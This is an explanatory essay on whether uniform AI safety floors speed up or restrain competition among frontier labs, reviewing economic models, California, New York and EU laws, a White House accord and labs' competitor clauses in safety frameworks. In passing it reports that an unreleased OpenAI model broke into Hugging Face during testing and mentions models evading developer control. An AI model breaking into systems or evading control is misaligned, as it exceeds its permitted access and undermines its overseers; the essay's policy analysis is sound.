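# Do uniform safety floors intensify capability competition among AI developers?

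## What the question asks

A uniform safety floor is a minimum safety requirement that applies equally to every AI developer it covers and leaves each free to do more. It might require each developer to test new models for dangerous abilities, or to spend a set fraction of its computing power on safety research. Capability competition is rivalry among labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, over how capable their models are and how soon they have them. Supporters of safety floors mostly expect them to reduce this rivalry, but there is also an argument that floors intensify it.

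In an invented example, three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell similar models. Alder tests each model for four months before release, and some banks and hospitals pay extra for that. Birch and Cedar test for one month. A new law then requires all three to test for four months. Alder doesn't have to change its testing, but it loses the advantage of testing longer than its competitors. Its managers need another reason for customers to choose it, and releasing a better model sooner is an obvious one. Birch and Cedar lose the three months they gained on every release by testing less. Whether the law speeds up the three labs or slows them down depends on which loss matters more.

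### The claim that a floor intensifies the race

The argument from Alder's side has three links:

1. Labs now compete partly on safety.
2. A uniform floor shrinks the safety difference between them.
3. The displaced rivalry goes into speed, rather than into price, reliability or service.

Economists would say that Alder has lost its differentiation, meaning a difference from rivals that buyers, staff or investors can recognise and that reduces direct competition. If labs compete on safety, they can enter a race to the top, in which each strengthens safety in response to the others because it attracts staff, customers or approval. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, describes creating such a race as a founding aim of the lab in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On Amodei's account, the race works largely through recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why. If few buyers or recruits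 choose a lab for its safety, the floor has no such competition to displace, and the argument fails at its first step.

Whether the floor removes the difference depends on its height. A floor at the level of the safest lab equalises labs much more than one that only raises the least safe. If the law required two months of testing, Alder would still test for twice the legal minimum and could keep advertising this. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes such a combination, with enforceable standards for all firms and a market that rewards firms for exceeding them.

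The step most easily taken for granted is that Alder will compete on speed once it can't stand out on safety. It could instead cut its prices or promise fewer outages. Alder was also presumably already developing models as fast as it thought worthwhile. Even if speed is now the most visible thing left to compete on, Alder will go faster only if the law raises what it earns from extra speed.

Uniform safety floors could instead reduce capability competition. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a lab does more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it leads the field, and that leading also accelerates the field. A lab that wants to raise those standards therefore has a motive to develop capabilities quickly, and a law that raised them would weaken that motive.

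The argument works only if all three links hold. Someone who gives each link a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a chance of about one in three.

### The claim that a floor restrains it

The opposing argument starts with Birch and Cedar, which were moving faster by testing less thoroughly. The floor prevents this. Safety work also takes staff time and computing power that a lab could otherwise put into its next model, so requiring more of it should, on its face, slow every lab that was doing less than the floor requires.

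The argument is older than the current laws on frontier AI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that *AI and Society* published in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can get ahead by skimping on precautions, so each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach a Nash equilibrium, which may be very dangerous. In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone, but they may all prefer a different outcome that they could reach only by changing together.

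In a race to the bottom, rivals weaken safety in turn because each fears losing ground. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treated this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each does better by cutting back on safety. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces had together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. In their account, government regulation removes the option to underinvest in safety or makes it more expensive. Their analysis assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true of AI.

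More recent work keeps the same structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, attribute the race to the bottom to the timing of release. In their model, two firms each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe system now or test it first, and a first-mover advantage can push both to deploy too early. They see this market failure as a rationale for regulating AI risk. But firms in the same model can also hold back to learn from a rival's release, so competition does not always hurry labs.

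Policy advocates put the point more bluntly. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* defends New York's law on frontier models, arguing that minimum standards free companies from competitive pressure to cut corners and that such standards have already done so for cybersecurity in the state. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, holds the companies responsible for the race. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, though nobody can check this.

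There is little direct evidence on behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race with a safe and an unsafe way to advance. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. That fits the story about Birch and Cedar, although the participants, unlike AI developers, did not answer to customers, boards or courts.

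This side of the argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the resources for extra safety work must come out of capability research. They could instead come from the computing power a lab uses to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a safety floor that moves computing power from customers to safety and leaves capability research untouched. Under such a floor, customers get less service for a while, but the next model arrives on the same date.

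Both claims can be true, since a floor can stop corner-cutting and still push Alder towards speed. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that companies which agree not to compete on safety investment may still compete in research and development. The early model by Armstrong and colleagues cannot settle which effect is larger, because it fixes each team's ability in advance and lets the team choose only its level of precaution. Once that choice is removed, the teams have no other way to compete.

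### Racing harder, faster development and higher risk

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three outcomes. Labs may race harder, meaning that each puts more of its effort into getting ahead. Development may get faster, meaning that a given level of capability arrives sooner. And total risk may rise, meaning that a serious accident or loss of control somewhere in the industry becomes more likely. People tend to infer the third from the first, but a floor can keep harder racing from speeding up development, or keep faster development from raising total risk.

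Suppose Birch used to spend six months building a model and one month testing it. Under the new law, it races to build a model in five months, then tests it for four. Its staff work at a more frantic pace, but its models now come out every nine months instead of every seven.

Labs can race harder while the risk of catastrophe falls, according to the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The model follows three labs as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making its AI more capable (its research share) and 5 percent to safety research (its safety share), and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75 percent. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25 percent on every lab, the labs raise their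 research share to 75 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent.

This case shows all three outcomes. The labs race much harder, putting 50% more of their computing power into capability. Development gets only somewhat faster, because research in the model has diminishing returns. Gan's formula for arrival dates puts the length of the period at about 16 months, down from 18. Risk drops by more than twenty percentage points, because the extra safety knowledge lowers it more than the extra haste raises it.

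The figures describe a scenario and do not estimate real danger. The 75 percent starting risk is an input taken from a forecasting group's worked example, and the labs in the model stop serving customers entirely to reach a research share that high, which no company that needs revenue would do lightly. The result also does not confirm the argument from Alder's side. Customers in the model do not choose labs for their safety, so the labs have no safety reputation to lose. They speed up because the added safety makes speed less dangerous to them.

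A floor can lower risk and still leave much of it. In Gan's calibration, with the same 25 percent safety share, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent if a common rule also sets every lab's research share. Such a rule would be a pace limit, which restricts how fast capabilities may grow, whereas a floor sets how safely each model must be built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms, likewise finds that even very rapid progress in safety does not eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms race.

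In other settings the three outcomes do move together. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the market, which speeds up development and makes harm more likely. The growing number of rivals causes this shift, and nothing in the model keeps safety effort from falling. A safety floor is meant to limit that fall, so applying the finding to a regulated industry requires further argument.

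The offset is the part of a floor's safety gain that is lost because labs respond by moving faster. As a rough illustration, suppose an industry releases ten models a year, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, which makes 0.1 expected accidents a year. A floor then cuts the chance per model to 0.8 percent. If the labs respond by releasing twelve models a year, the expected number falls to 0.096, and the public is slightly better off. If they release thirteen, it rises to 0.104, and the public is slightly worse off even though each model is safer. The offset in this example passes 100 percent between twelve and thirteen releases a year.

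Even the link between speed and risk can vary. In Gan's model, slower development helps because safety researchers learn during the added months. When Gan removes that learning from the model, slowing down makes matters worse because it only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems.

### Measuring rivalry

Three measures can show whether rivalry over capability has grown. The research share best reflects how hard a lab is racing, because it records what the lab gives up for speed, but outsiders can rarely observe it directly. The time between releases is public and easy to count, but it includes time spent on testing and marketing as well as building. A compulsory four-month test would lengthen Birch's interval just when its engineers were hurrying most, and a lab can shorten the interval by splitting one advance into two products.

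Capability indices combine scores from many tests into a single scale. The slope of such an index, in points gained per year, is the best available guide to the speed of development, but it reveals little about developers' motives. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, so capability would accelerate even if every lab kept its research share constant. A steeper slope after a new law takes effect is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it, and none of the three measures tracks risk.

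### The order of the questions

Someone judging a proposed rule can save effort by first asking the questions whose answers could settle the others.

1. What exactly does the rule make equal? A duty to publish a safety policy leaves labs free to differ in almost everything the policy contains. A duty to run the same tests to the same standard does not.
2. Did labs compete on safety in that respect before the rule? If they did not, there is no rivalry for the rule to displace.
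3. Was any lab gaining speed by staying below the new minimum? If none was, the rule has no corner-cutting to stop. When the answers here and to the previous question are both no, the rule will probably change the race very little in either direction.
4. If the rule does displace some rivalry, what would pay a lab best next: speed, price, reliability or service? The answer may differ between a lab that lives on business contracts and one that lives on investors' hopes of a breakthrough.
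5. Where will the time and computing power for compliance come from, capability research or customers?
6. How much safety does the rule add, and how large is the offset?
7. What is the realistic alternative? A floor that labs partly offset can be much better than no rule and still much worse than a floor combined with a pace limit.

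## Which obligations the current laws and accords make equal

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The laws and the accord mostly require each lab to write down how it manages dangerous capabilities and then follow what it wrote. Each lab still largely decides how safe its models must be, and no law or accord in place by December 2026 resembles the four-month test in the invented example.

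The main document in this system is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus across American states and international approaches that developers should be required to implement and publish such frameworks.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Level of safety or process | Binding force and maximum penalty | Time before training or release | Limit on speed |
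|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the main safety duties start at about 10^25 training operations | Mostly process, but providers must reduce serious risks and a regulator can judge the result | Act binding, Code voluntary; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for risk assessment, with no fixed period | None |
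| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Process and disclosure | Binding since 1 January 2026; $1 million per violation | Only as long as the lab's own framework requires | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Process and disclosure | Binding from 1 January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California, plus a filing with the state | None |
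| White House accord | Six signatories | Process | Voluntary; no penalty | No stated period | None |

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework and comply with it.

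The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to recognise capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies and its use of outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control. But the law doesn't fix the thresholds or the safeguards, and it requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, not to use them.

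Under this law, Alder could promise four months of testing and Birch one month, and both would comply. If Birch then tested for only two weeks, it would break the law. But it could rewrite its framework to promise two weeks, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This gives labs a reason to promise little, because a lab that keeps a modest promise avoids the penalty it would risk by breaking an ambitious one. But the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just counts as large, which earns about $1.4 million a day. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general would also hurt a company's reputation, but the money alone would hardly deter a lab that expected to gain weeks on a rival.

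The law also adds little delay. A developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. A large developer's report also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The assessments take time, but the law sets no minimum duration, so Birch keeps the three months it gained by testing less.

The law also doesn't bind every serious competitor equally. A new lab might spend billions of dollars on training while earning less than $500 million a year. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it wouldn't need a framework, and its report on each model could be limited to details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply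 only to large developers. A lab that found a more efficient way to train could also build an equally capable model below the 10^26 threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

New York's law follows the same pattern. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and a nearly identical framework duty. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Before it may develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement on its ownership and contacts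 with a new state office and pay a share of that office's costs. A prepared company can finish this paperwork without delaying a model.

Sources differ on the maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act. The amending text allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Either penalty is small for a company of this size.

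New York nearly set a required level of safety. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard was vague, but it applied to the model itself as well as the company's paperwork. The amendment replaced the whole article with the framework duty. The final Act also leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Transformer's case for the Act was that minimum standards free companies from pressure to cut corners. That argument therefore fits the 2025 bill better than the final law.

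### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its main safety duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test for these duties.

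The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

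The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns these duties into concrete steps. A company that signs its safety and security chapter writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it meets those criteria. The company also sends the Commission a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. When the Code opened for signature, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

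As in California, each lab writes its own criteria. But in the EU a lab can follow its own policy and still break the law, because the Act requires it to actually mitigate the risk. If the Commission finds the safeguards too weak, it can request stronger ones, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also impose much larger fines than either American state. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the 3 percent maximum is €600 million.

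European law could therefore come to set a common level of safety without any change to its text. If the Commission repeatedly told labs that one month was too short to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, every lab would learn what the minimum was. This depends on how the Commission uses powers it has held only since August 2026.

Neither the Act nor the Code limits how fast capabilities may grow. Developers must assess risks before release, which can delay a lab that would otherwise have skipped the assessment, but neither document sets a fixed waiting period. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, while the Code extends risk assessment into development.

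### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of them run their companies: Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia, which makes the chips that many labs use). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

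1. **Internal controls** track what models can do and how well they stay aligned with their developers' intentions, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team** makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
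4. **An independent board committee** oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The external auditor is the most demanding part, because neither state law requires one, but the auditor's task is narrow. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company designs the controls and decides what they are for. If Birch intended to test for one month and did so competently, an auditor could approve its controls, and another auditor could approve Alder's four months by the same standard.

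The accord may also have changed less than it seemed to at its signing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. Where a company lacked an outside auditor or a board committee, the accord would make its organisation more like those of its rivals. Press accounts of the terms mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings, so customers may not learn which company's controls performed better.

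Signing the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements and, as Gan notes, contains no penalties. It also doesn't address the pace of development, even though technology leaders had proposed slowing down before the meeting where the companies signed it. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Amodei, the signatory who had argued most prominently for slowing down, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

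The accord could still become stricter. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves room for later laws. If those meetings produced a shared list of tests with pass marks, the companies would begin to have a common level of safety, but still no legal duty to meet it.

### Federal law and pre-emption

A federal law could override (pre-empt) the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. The Trump administration has pushed for such a law since issuing an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and called on Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

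The most detailed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that a House Republican and a House Democrat presented in June 2026. It would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers its safety framework the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thinks the draft as a whole would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption.

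No federal law appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. In November, Amodei was still proposing a five-principle outline for federal legislation. Three of the principles concern assessment, testing and outside evaluators, and the other two would restrict the pace of development, which no current rule does.

If the June draft became law, it might equalise much the same obligations as the state laws do. Its provisions on frontier models closely follow those in California's and New York's laws and a similar bill in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three-year freeze would matter more for future obligations, because no state could try a higher floor while it lasted.

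### Equal disclosure, unequal safety

These laws and accords weaken the claim that current floors push labs into a capability race by making them equally safe. The American state laws let Alder test longer than Birch, and they require Birch to publish a policy that customers can compare with Alder's.

The state laws also make Alder's claims more credible. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own framework. A cautious customer has more reason to trust a safety promise that a company can be fined for breaking than an advertisement. California's legislature seems to have had a similar effect in mind, since it declared that greater transparency can advance competition as well as accountability and public trust.

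However, the gain in visibility is probably modest. Both legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though some gave inconsistent or insufficient information. The laws therefore mainly affect the developers that disclosed least. Each lab also defines its own thresholds, so a customer can't easily tell whether one lab's "high risk" means the same as another's. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details.

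Customers learn even less about how well the policies work in practice. In both states, reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public-records laws, and the state's yearly summary must combine them without naming the companies. A bank could compare Alder's and Birch's frameworks and still not learn from the state which company had had a serious incident. In Europe, signatories of the Code send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

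The same freedom weakens the opposing claim that floors stop labs from gaining speed by doing less safety work. A disclosure rule holds Birch to what it promised, but Birch can still choose to promise little. The rule could shame Birch into testing for longer, but only if customers, staff or investors read the frameworks and act on them. The EU's duty to mitigate risk is the main exception, because a regulator can reject safeguards that a lab considers sufficient.

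Disclosure rules can also gradually turn into common safety levels. Both state laws require a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices into its framework. Once a detailed standard exists, a lab that ignores it will have to explain why in public. The effect of an amendment to these laws therefore depends on whether it requires labs to describe a practice or to adopt one. A duty to "describe" how a lab uses outside assessors leaves Alder and Birch as different as before, whereas a duty to give assessors eight weeks with every model before release would make the two labs' practices more alike and could delay Birch's next model.

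## How company safety frameworks respond to rivals

Current laws mostly hold labs to policies that the labs write themselves, so a lot depends on what those policies allow when a rival is less careful. Several frontier safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the lab's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Some of these clauses let a lab weaken its safeguards when a rival is less careful, while others commit it to matching a rival that is more careful. A legal floor matters much more for the first kind of clause.

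### From capability threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds in each. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

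OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It tries to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, can check the automated results. A model that reaches High capability needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

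OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's top leadership makes the decision. A board committee oversees that decision, and nobody outside the company can veto it.

In August 2026, this process slowed Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and acknowledged in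 *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The framework calls for a complete halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI describes slowing and partially delaying the work, so the written rule seems to have left its leaders some discretion.

OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, which according to Constantin takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI therefore needs about 120 chips for monitored work that a rival without monitoring could do with 100, and competitor clauses exist because of disadvantages like this.

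OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, a step it announced on 18 August after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. It does not appear to have published the new text by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the competitor clause of April 2025 will survive.

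### Clauses that let a lab relax

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

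OpenAI included that last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. It stops two labs from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither may go below the other. But the limit depends on the least careful rival, so if a third lab with no such policy halved its safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own by almost as much.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not apply the competitor clause's conditions to this step.

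Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in a different direction, as shown in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept some of the reasoning. The September version describes certain safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

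Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a rival's release could affect whether a model meets the critical threshold. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, once one lab had released such a model, a second model with the same abilities could never be critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

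By one count, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Most of these passages appeared within a six-month period. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The labs do read one another's policies. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework for some of its own criteria and compares its reports with Anthropic's. The dates don't prove that the labs copied the clauses, but they suggest that imitation can spread exceptions as well as safeguards.

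### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a broader exception let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk.

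Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also turned some of the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections whatever rivals did. It added a promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that was clearly more effective and that it could adopt at similar cost.

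Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did less. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the race-to-the-bottom argument as made by a lab that expects to lose the race. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen and that it was changing the policy in anticipation.

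Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The second was that governments had moved slowly on safety. The third was that one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that considered the highest level of security "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

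### What Anthropic now promises

The current promises about rivals are in an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. They cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
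| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To meet or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. The July revision clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. Until a model meets the standard, neither promise to delay applies.

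The table omits the case that worries people most, in which several labs are nearly level and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and a single rival with weak safeguards would cancel the promise in the second row. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

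The argument about displaced rivalry overlooks how these promises could interact with a legal floor. A law requiring every leading lab to show convincingly that it had contained catastrophic risk would help create the situation in the second row. Anthropic's promise to delay would then apply, and Anthropic would do more than the law required if its rivals did. A duty to publish a policy would not have this effect, because a lab can publish one without being able to show that it has contained the risk.

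### Objections to the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment. They feared that without it the company was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have shown the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report could not. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. And if collective action was really the problem, they argued, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

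They came to a more positive view on closer reading. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the old commitment had always had an escape clause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and used that clause, it would have had a motive to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. They also valued the new requirement to publish regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and thought the promise to match better safeguards could support a race to the top.

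Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed that admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the old policy later. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. Its employees had described the policy as binding and dismissed doubters, and the company had benefited from the goodwill. In his view, the broken promises make future coordination harder among labs and between labs and governments. He also expected the comparison with rivals to become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk.

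Mowshowitz reads the new policy as meaning that Anthropic is willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless others have committed themselves. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. But his point about trust also applies to safety floors. A voluntary commitment restrains rivals only if they believe it, and a lab that has withdrawn one pause commitment will find it harder to convince anyone that it will keep another. A legal floor depends much less on trust between labs, provided that someone enforces it.

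### When relaxing adds no risk

A lab that loosens its safeguards because a rival is careless relies on the claim that its model will be no more dangerous than those already available. Williams and colleagues accept that it often makes sense to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

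To justify relaxing its own safeguards, a lab has to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as it seems and that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and both are difficult. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution. A lab knows less about a rival's model than about its own, and some safeguards don't show in a model's behaviour. A lab under competitive pressure is also likely to err toward judging its rival careless, since that conclusion saves it time and money.

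The lab must then show that relaxing would leave total risk about the same, and the answer varies with the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and Cedar's poorly protected model would provide it. Alder could relax without adding to the danger only under these conditions:

- **Awareness:** the terrorist knows that Cedar's model can help.
- **Easy switching:** the terrorist can start using Cedar's model with little trouble.
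- **No gain from combination:** Alder's model offers nothing useful on top of Cedar's.

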